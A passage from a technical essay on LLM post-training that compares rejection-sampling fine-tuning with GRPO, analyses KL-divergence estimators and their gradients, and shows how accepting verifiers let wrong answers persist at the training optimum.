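Best-of-n needs a new batch of samples for every query. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning applies the same filter once to make training data, so that a single response from the trained model is more likely to pass. The simplest version draws $n$ responses to each training prompt from the reference model, runs the verifier on them and discards the failures. It then trains the model on the remaining responses with the ordinary next-token loss. This loss has no reward or KL term, and training doesn't need the reference model after sampling.

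### The loss is a forward KL

With enough samples, the kept responses to a prompt follow the filtered model $\pi^*$. Their average loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)+H(\pi^*).$$

The entropy $H(\pi^*)$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, so minimising the loss minimises the forward KL to the filtered model. Kruszewski and colleagues derive the same result from distributional policy gradients, where the importance weights on samples from the reference model filter out the failures. They note that in practice a distributional policy gradient method wastes fewer samples on failures because it samples from the improving policy, and that it keeps drawing new samples, whereas a model trained on a fixed pool can overfit to it.

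### How far the trained model moves

The filtered model, which is the target of fine-tuning, has a KL divergence of $-\log p$ nats from the reference model. The trained model's divergence can be larger, because nothing in the loss keeps it within that bound.

Overfitting can make the gap very large. Suppose the pool holds 80 different passing responses to a prompt, each 1,000 tokens long, with an average log-probability of −0.3 per token under the reference model. The policy with the lowest loss on this pool gives each response a probability of 1/80. Its KL divergence from the reference model is $300-\log 80$, or about 296 nats. Real training runs stop long before this point because the learning rate and the number of passes over the data limit them. Underfitting instead leaves the model short of the target, with a pass rate below 1. Neither case covers prompts outside the training set, where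 the model may also forget things.

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares GRPO with RAFT++, which trains only on passing samples and keeps drawing new ones from the current model. Early in training on mathematics problems, divergence from the starting model rose faster under RAFT++. Part of the difference reflects RAFT++'s faster initial learning, and the result doesn't show that RAFT++ exceeded $-\log p$ on any prompt. But training only on passing samples did not keep the policy closer to its starting point than GRPO did.

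### What a second round can add

Many recipes repeat the procedure, sampling each round from the latest model. If the first round fits the filtered model $\pi^*$ exactly, every sample in the second round passes the check. The kept samples still follow $\pi^*$, so the expected gradient is zero and the second round changes nothing. In contrast, restarting KL-penalised training with the previous optimum as the reference model makes the target sharper every time.

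Gains from later rounds must therefore have other sources, such as correcting an imperfect fit from earlier rounds. After one round, Khalifa and colleagues' GPT-2 used "amazing" in 56% of its outputs, up from 0.46%. With the same amount of sampling, a second round would keep about 120 times as many samples as the first, and it would start much closer to the target.

Later rounds can also produce rare successes that earlier rounds missed, often because training on other prompts has helped. For a prompt with pass rate $p=0.001$, a batch of 64 samples contains no pass 94% of the time, so the first round usually provides no sample from that prompt to train on. If training on related prompts raises the pass rate to 0.02, the next batch of 64 has a 73% chance of containing a pass.

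Later rounds can also lose solution methods. A policy that always passes is a fixed point, even if it always writes the same answer. After the first round, the procedure samples from the latest model and never uses the reference model again, so nothing restores a method that has disappeared. If a method accounts for 10% of passing responses, a set of 16 kept samples leaves it out 19% of the time.

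The fixed-point argument also assumes that a given response to a given prompt always gets the same verdict. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a toy model in which this assumption fails. Reasoning is a walk through a graph of steps, and one starting state stands for many problem instances that the policy can't tell apart. Each valid path solves only some of these instances. If one path solves 80% of them and another solves 20%, each exact round of filtering multiplies the odds of the first path over the second by four, and five rounds multiply them by 1,024.

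Bu and colleagues prove that, in their model, training with REINFORCE, RAFT, PPO or GRPO without a KL penalty eventually makes every rare valid path arbitrarily improbable. Unlike ordinary RAFT, their version also differentiates through the sampling step, but one ordinary RAFT step on fresh samples has the same expected gradient as REINFORCE with a 0/1 reward, which the theorem also covers. They also prove that adding a KL penalty or rejecting easy instances helps preserve the rare paths, and they warn against applying the results directly to large models. A real network can tell its prompts apart, but it may show a weaker form of this effect if it treats similar prompts alike.

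### Early versions and expectation-maximisation

STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) is an early version of the loop for language models. As Xiong and colleagues describe it, STaR generates one response per problem by always choosing the most probable token, keeps the response if the answer is right, and retrains from the original model in every round. For difficult problems, it puts the correct answer in the prompt and asks for reasoning that leads to it. The resulting samples come from the model's distribution given the answer, so training on them no longer targets the filtered model exactly.

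RFT, from Yuan and colleagues in 2023, samples many reasoning paths from fine-tuned models and adds the correct ones to the training data. RAFT, from Dong and colleagues in 2023, samples several responses per prompt, keeps those with the highest reward and continues training the current model on them. ReST-EM, from Singh and colleagues, runs a few rounds of sampling, filtering with a pass-or-fail check and fine-tuning.

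The "EM" in the last name stands for *expectation-maximisation*, a standard method for fitting models with unobserved variables. Here the unobserved variable is the response, and the observation is that it passes. Let $\mu_\theta$ be the policy's pass rate on a prompt. For any distribution $q$ over passing responses, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\log\mu_\theta\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+H(q).$$

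The two sides are equal when $q$ is the current policy conditioned on passing. The expectation step draws from this $q$ by sampling from the policy and filtering. The maximisation step fine-tunes on the kept samples, which raises the first term on the right. Since the bound was tight before the update, $\log\mu_\theta$ must rise by at least as much as the bound. With exact averages and equal weight for every prompt, a round therefore cannot lower the sum of the log pass rates on the training prompts.

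The evidence lower bound for the KL penalty has a similar derivation, but the reference model stays fixed and the policy is $q$. In expectation-maximisation, the model changes each round and the reference model is only the starting point.

### Easy prompts supply most of the data

The guarantee depends on equal weights, and the obvious implementation doesn't provide them. If training pools every passing sample, a prompt contributes in proportion to its pass rate $p_x$, and the loss becomes

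$$\sum_x p_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_x\,\|\,\pi_\theta)+H(\pi^*_x)\Big].$$

Conditional DPG was designed to correct this weighting, which gives the least weight to the prompts with the most room for improvement.

In *Is It RL or Data?*, for example, Chaudhry (2026) drew 192 responses to each of 100 prompts from Qwen3-4B-Base. Thirty-four of the prompts were hard, meaning that the model had solved each at most once in eight earlier attempts. These 34 prompts supplied only 595 of the 7,961 distinct correct responses, or 7.5% of the training data. Five prompts supplied no correct responses.

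The simplest remedy is to limit how many samples each prompt can contribute. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, tested this on models that judge code. The model has to pick the only program that passes all its tests from two to five candidates. A program computes the reward by comparing the model's choice with the recorded test results. With 16 responses per prompt and a 14-billion-parameter model, RAFT trained on all correct responses reached an average accuracy of 51.2%, compared with 32.1% for random guessing. Keeping at most five correct responses per prompt raised the accuracy to 67.2%.

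Venkatkrishna and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting on easy examples. The limit brings the prompts' weights closer together but doesn't equalise them. With 16 samples per prompt, a prompt at $p=0.9$ supplies 18 times as many correct responses as one at $p=0.05$, and a limit of five correct responses per prompt reduces the ratio to about six.

### Three comparisons with RL

Xiong and colleagues found that training on passing samples can come close to GRPO. They used about 860,000 mathematics problems, sampled four responses to each of 1,024 problems per iteration, and tuned each method separately. The table shows accuracy averaged over three benchmarks. RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratios and clipping to RAFT. Reinforce-Rej is plain REINFORCE without the prompts whose responses all pass or all fail.

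| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | LLaMA-3.2-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, but GRPO then overtook it.

Chaudhry found a much larger gap on a synthetic counting task, in which the model filters and transforms a range of integers and reports one number. He trained each method with three random seeds. He tuned rejection-sampling fine-tuning over 27 training runs but used one existing recipe for GRPO, with $\beta=0$. GRPO led by 8.4 points on easy prompts, 9.2 on mixed prompts and 10.9 on prompts selected because the starting model sometimes solved them. Both methods had the same number of samples on the first two sets. GRPO's responses hit the length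 limit more often, but it still led by at least 6 points when he counted every cut-off response in favour of rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

Single-round fine-tuning hardly changed accuracy when the model always chose the most probable token. The fine-tuned models scored between 65.9% and 69.6%, and the starting model scored 67.3%. Accuracy on random samples rose from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%, but this may only reflect better formatting, since a GRPO run rewarded for stating any final answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3% on random samples.

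On the selected set, three rounds of sampling from the latest model recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30%. This figure is uncertain because evaluating the same model on a different machine changed its accuracy by up to 2.3 points, and the three-round version also trained for more steps.

Differences between the two studies probably explain much of the disagreement. Xiong and colleagues drew new samples at every iteration from a very large set of problems. Chaudhry sampled only once, from at most 100 prompts, and trained on those samples several times, which makes overfitting more likely and gives rare successes less chance to appear later. His result shows that data sampled once from the starting model was not enough in this setting, but it doesn't show that a filter applied at every step would fail.

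The code-judging experiment complicates this explanation. Venkatkrishna and colleagues drew new samples after every gradient step and kept at most five correct ones per prompt, but GRPO still led RAFT by 12 to 13 points at all three model sizes. Old samples can't have caused that gap. With Olmo3-7B, a model from a second family, the gap was 5.4 points.

Part of the gap comes from responses that never state a valid choice and so count as wrong. The last column of this table divides accuracy by the share of responses with a valid choice.

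| Model size | Method | Accuracy (%) | Valid choice (%) | Accuracy when valid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | RAFT | 32.3 | 73.4 | 44.0 |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 44.4 | 99.3 | 44.7 |
| 7B | RAFT | 52.7 | 84.7 | 62.2 |
| 7B | GRPO | 65.1 | 93.2 | 69.8 |
| 14B | RAFT | 67.2 | 97.1 | 69.2 |
| 14B | GRPO | 80.5 | 96.0 | 83.9 |

At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO's lead comes almost entirely from finishing with a valid choice. At 14 billion, the GRPO model is better at judging code, and formatting accounts for none of its lead. GRPO also had an explicit penalty for format errors and a different learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using failing samples. GRPO had a small KL penalty ($\beta=0.001$, with the reference model updated every 100 steps), while RAFT had none. But a KL penalty isn't necessary for this kind of lead, since GRPO also led in Chaudhry's experiment, where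 $\beta$ was zero.

### What failing samples add

If the samples come from the current policy, one gradient step on the passing ones is a REINFORCE step with a 0/1 reward. Failing samples enter the update only through the baseline, so on average they don't change its direction. Any effect they have must come from lower noise, different weights across prompts, or several steps on the same data.

Sampling noise can change the policy even on a prompt it always answers correctly. Suppose it writes two correct answers, A and B, with equal probability, and a batch of four contains three A's and one B. Training on the passing samples makes A more likely, although A is no better than B. The next batch is then more likely to contain mostly A's, and over many batches the policy can drift toward a single answer. In GRPO, all four advantages are zero, so this batch has no effect on the policy.

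This drift probably contributes to the loss of entropy that Xiong and colleagues observed. Entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO, and progress slowed once entropy was low. Raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, which allows larger increases in token probability, kept entropy more stable and improved later training. The loss of entropy therefore seems to be part of why GRPO overtook RAFT++.

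The expected gradients are no longer equal when training makes repeated passes over a fixed pool. The pool also lacks the information in failing samples, which show which of the model's likely responses are wrong. On a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time, a group of eight samples contains 7.6 failures on average. In Chaudhry's experiment, the starting model solved 29% of the hard test problems. The models from single-round fine-tuning solved 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models solved 41% to 58%. GRPO also drew new samples 300 times, so failing samples may account for only part of the difference.

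Failing samples can also harm training. Xiong and colleagues used rewards of −1 and +1. With these rewards, REINFORCE without a baseline lowers the probability of every sampled response when all of them fail. Leaving out prompts where every response failed produced the largest improvement in their tests on LLaMA, while leaving out prompts where every response was correct helped little. They conclude that GRPO's main advantage is that it ignores prompts where every response fails. But subtracting the group's average reward also cancels the signal from these prompts, and this change alone did not improve the reward in their tests, so their explanation seems incomplete.

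Chaudhry tested a related idea by restricting the training set in advance to prompts where the starting model had both passed and failed. The fine-tuned model scored 2.7 points lower than the one trained on the full set, although he had predicted that the restriction would recover most of GRPO's advantage over fine-tuning on the mixed prompts. Choosing the prompts that give GRPO a learning signal was not enough to reproduce its results, at least when the starting model generated the samples and most of them still came from easy prompts.

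## How training code estimates the KL term

The objectives in the previous sections contain an exact KL divergence, but training code has to estimate it from a few sampled responses. The formula used, and whether the code adds the result to the reward or to the loss, can change what the penalty does. The version that GRPO made popular does not produce the gradient of the reverse KL that the objective specifies.

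### Three estimators

The exact divergence is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{5000}$ responses of 1,000 tokens, so no program can add them up. The sum does split into one divergence per token:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

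Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Computing each inner divergence exactly would require keeping both models' full next-token distributions at every position, or 130,000 numbers per model instead of one. Most recipes therefore use only the probabilities of the token the policy sampled.

Let $w=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$ for a sampled token or response $y$. The usual estimators come from a blog post by John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper:

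$$k_1=-\log w,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log w)^2,\qquad k_3=w-1-\log w .$$

The KL divergence is by definition the average of $k_1$ over the policy's samples, so $k_1$ is an unbiased estimator. It is negative for any sample to which the reference model gives a higher probability than the policy does. $k_3$ adds $w-1$ to $k_1$. Because $w-1$ averages to zero, $k_3$ is also unbiased, and it is never negative. $k_2$ is biased but accurate when the two models are close.

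The table shows the estimators applied to the toy case with five responses, treated as a single choice, and to the policy whose reverse KL is 1.22 nats.

| Response | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $\pi_\theta$ | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.05 | −1.48 | 1.10 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 1.59 | 1.26 | 0.79 |
| 4 and 5, each | 0.25 | 0.01 | −3.22 | 5.18 | 20.78 |
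| Average under the policy | | | 1.22 | 1.28 | 1.22 |
| Standard deviation | | | 1.03 | 0.60 | 2.81 |

*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the usual reasons for GRPO's choice of $k_3$, which are that it has lower variance and is never negative. The lower variance depends on the policy staying near the reference model. If the reference model gives two tokens probability 0.5 each and the policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.020 nats, and the standard deviation is 0.20 for $k_1$ and 0.0055 for $k_3$. In the toy case, where the policy has moved far away, $k_3$ has the highest variance of the three estimators because rare samples of responses 4 and 5 produce very large values.

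### An unbiased value can have the wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the divergence more than its value. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that differentiating an unbiased estimate usually gives the wrong gradient. For any estimator $k$,

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta k(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[k(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

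The $\nabla_\theta k$ term describes how the estimate changes for a fixed sample. The other term arises because changing $\theta$ also changes which samples the policy draws. When the estimate is in the loss, automatic differentiation produces only the $\nabla_\theta k$ term. If the estimate is in the reward instead, the code treats it as a fixed number, so the policy gradient produces only the other term.

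When $k_1$ is in the loss, its gradient on each sample is $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$, which averages to zero, so the penalty only adds noise, whatever the value of $\beta$. Putting $k_1$ in the reward gives the correct expected gradient, because the term this omits averages to zero. Putting $k_2$ in the loss gives $k_1\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$, which is also correct in expectation, even though $k_2$ is a biased estimate of the KL.

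GRPO puts $k_3$ in the loss. Its gradient on each sample is $(1-w)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$. The 1 contributes nothing on average, which leaves

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[w\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta).$$

This is the gradient of the forward KL, although the average value of $k_3$ is the reverse KL. (Tang and Munos swap the names, calling the forward KL "reverse".) The pull toward the reference model comes entirely from the $w-1$ term, which was added to reduce noise. Tang and Munos note that multiplying this term by any constant $\lambda$ leaves the KL estimate unbiased but multiplies the penalty's gradient by $\lambda$.

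With $k_3$ in the reward, the expected gradient of the penalty is the gradient of the reverse KL minus the forward KL. The objective therefore increases with the forward KL. For a single choice, it has no maximum, because the forward KL grows without limit as the policy's probability of a response approaches zero, while the reverse KL stays finite.

The next table shows one gradient step of size 1 on the penalty alone, for a softmax with one logit per response.

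| Response | Correct gradient ($k_1$ in reward or $k_2$ in loss) | $k_1$ in loss | $k_3$ in loss | $k_3$ in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 2 | +0.14 | 0 | +0.17 | −0.03 |
| 3 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.70 | +0.38 |
| 4 and 5, each | +0.04 | 0 | +0.24 | −0.20 |

The policy writes response 3 almost five times as often as the reference model does, so a penalty should make it less likely. $k_3$ in the loss does this, but it also raises the probability of responses 4 and 5, which fail the verifier, more than five times as strongly as the correct gradient does. $k_3$ in the reward makes response 3 even more likely. It assigns a penalty of 20.78 to a response that the policy already writes too rarely, so the policy learns to write that response even less often.

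Tang and Munos tested the consequences on problems with 100 possible responses and random rewards. With the correct gradient, the policy came closer to the tilted distribution as the number of samples per step increased. With $k_3$ in the loss, more samples stopped helping beyond a point, because the policy was converging to the one that is optimal under the forward-KL penalty. When the reward comes from a verifier, responses sampled from that policy pass less often than responses sampled from the tilted distribution.

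### Penalties on tokens and on whole responses

An early token in a response affects how far the later text diverges from the reference model. Suppose the policy and the reference model assign the same probability to starting a solution with "Factor", and likewise for "Try". After "Factor" the policy's text diverges by 2 nats on average, and after "Try" by 20. The full gradient of the sequence-level KL discourages "Try", because it multiplies each token's $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ by the sum of the log ratios from that token to the end. A penalty that differentiates each token's divergence separately uses only that token's own log ratio, which is zero for the first token, so it does not discourage "Try".

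Even an exact token-level loss therefore gives only part of the gradient. Using $k_3$ in the loss gives the gradient of a forward KL on each next token, averaged over prefixes sampled from the policy. A sequence-level forward KL would average over prefixes sampled from the reference model. Tang and Munos conclude that GRPO's version isn't even a partial gradient of any standard sequence-level divergence.

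To check how much this matters for language models, they then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with string matching as the reward. At $\beta=0.001$, $k_3$ in the loss and the correct token-level gradient gave similar rewards at the same measured KL divergence. They attribute this to forward and reverse KL being almost equal while the policy is still close to the reference model.

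The difference was large when the models started far apart. In a separate experiment without a reward, Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while $k_3$ in the loss barely reduced it. Sequence-level gradients reduced it faster than the token-level gradient, especially when their noise was reduced. A long RL run that moves far from its reference model might show a similar difference, but Tang and Munos did not test this.

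### Which combinations train well

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with a program that checks the final answer, at $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They sampled five responses per prompt, each at most 1,024 tokens long, and computed advantages with RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. Every update used fresh samples from the current policy.

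| Estimator and position | Expected gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in reward | correct | stable |
| $k_1$ in loss | zero | unstable at several values of $\beta$ |
| $k_3$ in reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| $k_3$ in loss | forward KL on each token | stable |

With $k_1$ in the loss, the Llama model was unstable at every coefficient except 0.1. The Qwen model was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, and the paper's text and figure caption are inconsistent about 0.1. Shah and colleagues suggest that the term adds noise to each update even though its average is zero. The stable Qwen runs performed much like training without a penalty, as expected from the derivation.

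They tested the two stable combinations on mathematics (MATH500 and MATH²) and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were unlike the training problems. At $\beta=0.05$, $k_1$ in the reward did better than $k_3$ in the loss for both models:

| Model | Average relative gain on mathematics | Average relative gain on science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

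In a shorter run with Qwen at $\beta=0.1$, Shah and colleagues also put each estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores both terms of the gradient. All the combinations with a correct gradient beat $k_3$ in the loss. They conclude that correct gradients should be the default.

The comparison is imperfect because the same $\beta$ can produce penalties of different strengths. In the toy case, $k_3$ in the loss pulls response 3 down more than twice as hard as the correct gradient. Lower coefficients improved performance with both stable combinations, so $k_3$ in the loss may have scored lower partly because its penalty was stronger. A comparison at equal divergence would separate the effect of the penalty's strength from that of its direction, and Tang and Munos found little difference in such a comparison. Shah and colleagues measured a lower forward KL with $k_3$ in the loss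 and a lower entropy with $k_1$ in the reward, but they say neither explains the performance gap.

A correct penalty also did not always help. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the run without a KL term did better than all the runs with one at $\beta=0.1$.

The penalty was more useful in *asynchronous* training, where some machines generate responses while others update the policy, so the samples come from older versions of it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with $\beta=0.005$ and asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, where a higher level allows older samples. Training was unstable without a penalty, and also with $k_1$ in the loss or $k_3$ in the reward. It was stable with $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at level 10. None of the four combinations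 has a correct sequence-level gradient when the samples are old, so the derivation doesn't explain why two of them were stable.

### Corrected estimators

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on a large open-weight model, describes a correction to GRPO's penalty. The training code multiplies $k_3$ for each token by the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the sample. Averaging over next tokens $v$ from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ then gives

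$$\sum_v \pi_{\text{old}}(v)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(v)}\,k_3(v)=\sum_v\pi_\theta(v)\,k_3(v)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

for any $\theta$, so differentiating the left-hand side gives the correct token-level gradient. On each sample, the terms containing $w$ cancel, and the gradient is $\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,k_1\nabla\log\pi_\theta$.

The cancellation also removes a source of instability. If the reference model gives a token probability 0.25 and the policy gives it 0.0001, the original $k_3$ loss multiplies the token's gradient by about 2,500, whereas the corrected loss multiplies it by 7.8 if the sample comes from the current policy. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, such unbounded weights produced noisy updates that gradually degraded the samples. The correction applies only to the token-level gradient, and the prefixes still come from the older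 policy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also reports that mathematics often benefits from a weak KL penalty or none.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) corrects the gradient differently. Its estimator, k3+, has the value of $k_3$ but the gradient of $k_2$, which is correct for fresh samples. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses $k_2$ itself. It computes the penalty on whole responses, for which $k_3$ can become very large. If the reference model favours a response by 10 nats of log-probability, $k_3$ is about 22,000 and $k_2$ is 50. In a test on Sudoku, training was more stable with $k_2$.

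*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) uses more of the next-token distribution. Its top-k estimator computes the divergence exactly over the $k$ most probable tokens and samples one token to represent the rest. (This $k$ is unrelated to the one in pass@k.) With $k=32$, the estimator stores far less than the full distribution, and both its value and its token-level gradient are correct.

They tested it on Qwen2.5-3B, trained to answer questions with a search engine, using a slowly moving average of the policy as the reference model instead of a fixed one. Average accuracy over seven datasets was 34.8% with $k_3$, 36.4% with top-k reverse KL and 42.3% with top-k forward KL. Adding a term that spreads probability to less likely tokens raised the reverse KL result to 42.5%. In this experiment, deliberately minimising forward KL with less noise helped more than correcting the direction, so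 the forward direction of GRPO's gradient is not necessarily a disadvantage.

Zhang and Ba also disagree with Shah and colleagues about where the penalty belongs. They argue that sequence-level penalties are a poor choice for long reasoning because they penalise each token for everything that follows it. As evidence, they report that WARP, which uses a sequence-level penalty, reached only 10.6%, compared with 31.2% for ordinary GRPO. But this compares two whole methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. Response length may explain some of the disagreement, because the sum of later log ratios becomes noisier as responses get longer, and the MATH responses in Shah and colleagues' experiments were fairly short. A sequence-level penalty matches the stated objective but may be harder to train with.

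### Dividing by the standard deviation changes β

GRPO also divides the reward by its standard deviation, which is $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$ on a prompt with current pass rate $s$, but leaves the penalty in the loss unchanged. Multiplying the whole objective for that prompt by $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$ restores the original reward scale and shows the effective coefficient:

$$\beta_{\text{eff}}=\beta\sqrt{s(1-s)} .$$

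With $\beta=0.1$, the effective coefficient is 0.05 on a prompt the policy solves half the time and about 0.01 on one it solves 1% or 99% of the time. GRPO therefore penalises divergence least on the hardest and easiest prompts. If the code instead puts the penalty in the reward before dividing, the division scales the program's reward and the penalty equally, so their balance does not change.

The formula assumes very large groups. In groups of eight with a pass rate of $s=0.01$, 92% of groups contain no pass, so only the penalty affects the policy in those groups. Averaging over all groups gives an effective coefficient of about 0.038, nearly four times the formula's value. At $s=0.5$ the average is 0.054, close to the formula. With small groups, the penalty therefore weakens much less on hard prompts than the formula implies.

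As the policy improves, its pass rate changes and the effective coefficient changes with it. In Mroueh's idealised analysis, which assumes an exact KL term, the pass rate after round $n$ depends on the reference pass rate $p$ and the previous round's pass rate, $s_{n-1}$:

$$s_n=\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-p}{p}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{s_{n-1}(1-s_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}\Big)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the small stabilising constant. The exponential is always below 1, so every round's pass rate is above $p$, and so is any fixed point.

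The fixed point can depend sharply on $\beta$. For $p=0.1$, the pass rate settles at 0.45 with $\beta=1$, but with $\beta=0.5$ it reaches 0.99 after one round and almost exactly 1 after the next. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the optimum at $\beta=0.5$ would have a pass rate of 0.45. The division causes the jump because, once the pass rate is above one half, each gain reduces the standard deviation and weakens the penalty, which allows another gain.

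At low pass rates, the feedback can instead make the pass rate oscillate. For $p=0.001$ and $\beta=5$, the first round raises the pass rate to 0.35, because the penalty is very weak when almost every response fails. The standard deviation is then much larger, so the penalty is strong in the second round and the pass rate falls back to 0.0015. The recursion has a fixed point near 0.009, but Mroueh's condition guarantees that nearby pass rates converge to it only if $\beta$ is above about 5.3.

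Mroueh followed individual GSM8K questions during training and found that some pass rates rose quickly to 1 while others oscillated. This resembles the recursion. On average, the pass rates also moved closer to the predicted fixed points before levelling off. These results are suggestive evidence for the recursion, but real training takes small gradient steps on many prompts at once, which can cause oscillations for other reasons.

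### What experiments "with KL" actually optimised

Two papers can state the same objective and $\beta$ while their code trains toward different policies. If the code puts $k_1$ in the loss, a run "with KL" has no penalty on average, so its results can't be used to judge whether the penalty helps. If the code uses GRPO's usual settings, it penalises a forward KL on each token, with a strength that depends on the current pass rate. Tang and Munos name TRL and Open Instruct, two widely used open-source projects, as possibly affected by such errors.

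This affects how some of the earlier evidence should be read. Mroueh's formula assumes an exact reverse KL, but his GSM8K run used TRL's implementation of GRPO, so the policy may not have been moving toward the distribution the formula describes. Lee and colleagues found only small differences between GRPO with a reverse KL penalty and GRPO with a forward one. If their reverse-KL run used the standard $k_3$ loss, both runs followed forward-KL gradients, so the difference should be small.

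The tilted distribution predicts the result of a training run only if the code implements the reverse KL. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put $k_1$ in the reward in verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, three common libraries. The measured divergence from the reference model is a better basis than $\beta$ for comparing finished experiments, because it shows how far the policy moved whichever estimator the code used.

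## When the program accepts wrong answers

The tilted distribution favours whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong responses. A program may pass every available test and still fail on an input that the tests omit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. When rules compare mathematical answers, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right. Unit tests are less reliable. The original tests for MBPP accepted 15.3% of base-model samples that extended tests rejected, although only about half of these samples were wrong on inspection. Even a proof checker certifies only the formal statement, which may misrepresent the intended problem.

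### The share of errors at the optimum

Suppose that on one prompt the reference model gives correct responses a total probability of $c$, and wrong responses that pass a total probability of $h$. If the verifier accepts every correct response, the reference pass rate is $p=c+h$. The tilted distribution multiplies both probabilities by $e^{1/\beta}/Z$, so the wrong share of accepted responses is

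$$\rho=\frac{h\,e^{1/\beta}/Z}{(c+h)\,e^{1/\beta}/Z}=\frac{h}{c+h}.$$

The coefficient $\beta$ cancels, so it does not affect the proportions of answers that receive the same reward. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) reaches the same result for rewards with any number of levels. The result holds because changing the proportions within a level increases the KL divergence without increasing the reward.

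The table shows two prompts on which wrong responses pass equally often under the reference model.

| | Correct ($c=0.09$) | Wrong but accepted ($h=0.01$) | Correct ($c=0.001$) | Wrong but accepted ($h=0.01$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Optimum at $\beta=1$ | 0.209 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.027 |
| Optimum at $\beta=0.1$ | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.905 |
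| Limit as $\beta\to0$ | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.909 |

The wrong share is 10% on the easier prompt and 91% on the harder one in every row. The penalty doesn't remove errors, but it keeps them from displacing correct responses, which become more likely on both prompts. On the harder prompt, correct responses rise from 0.1% to 9%. This helps someone who can recognise a correct answer, but anyone who trusts the verifier will be wrong about nine times in ten.

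The verifier accepts about 1% of wrong responses on both prompts, so its false-positive rate does not show the difference between them. The relevant measure is precision, the fraction of accepted responses that are correct, which has to be measured on the reference model's own samples for each prompt.

An average over prompts can also mislead. Across these two prompts together, 18% of the reference model's accepted responses are wrong. After training at $\beta=0.1$, 50% are wrong, even though the share on each prompt is unchanged. The overall share rises because training adds more accepted responses on the harder prompt, where most of them are wrong.

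### Without the penalty, any share is optimal

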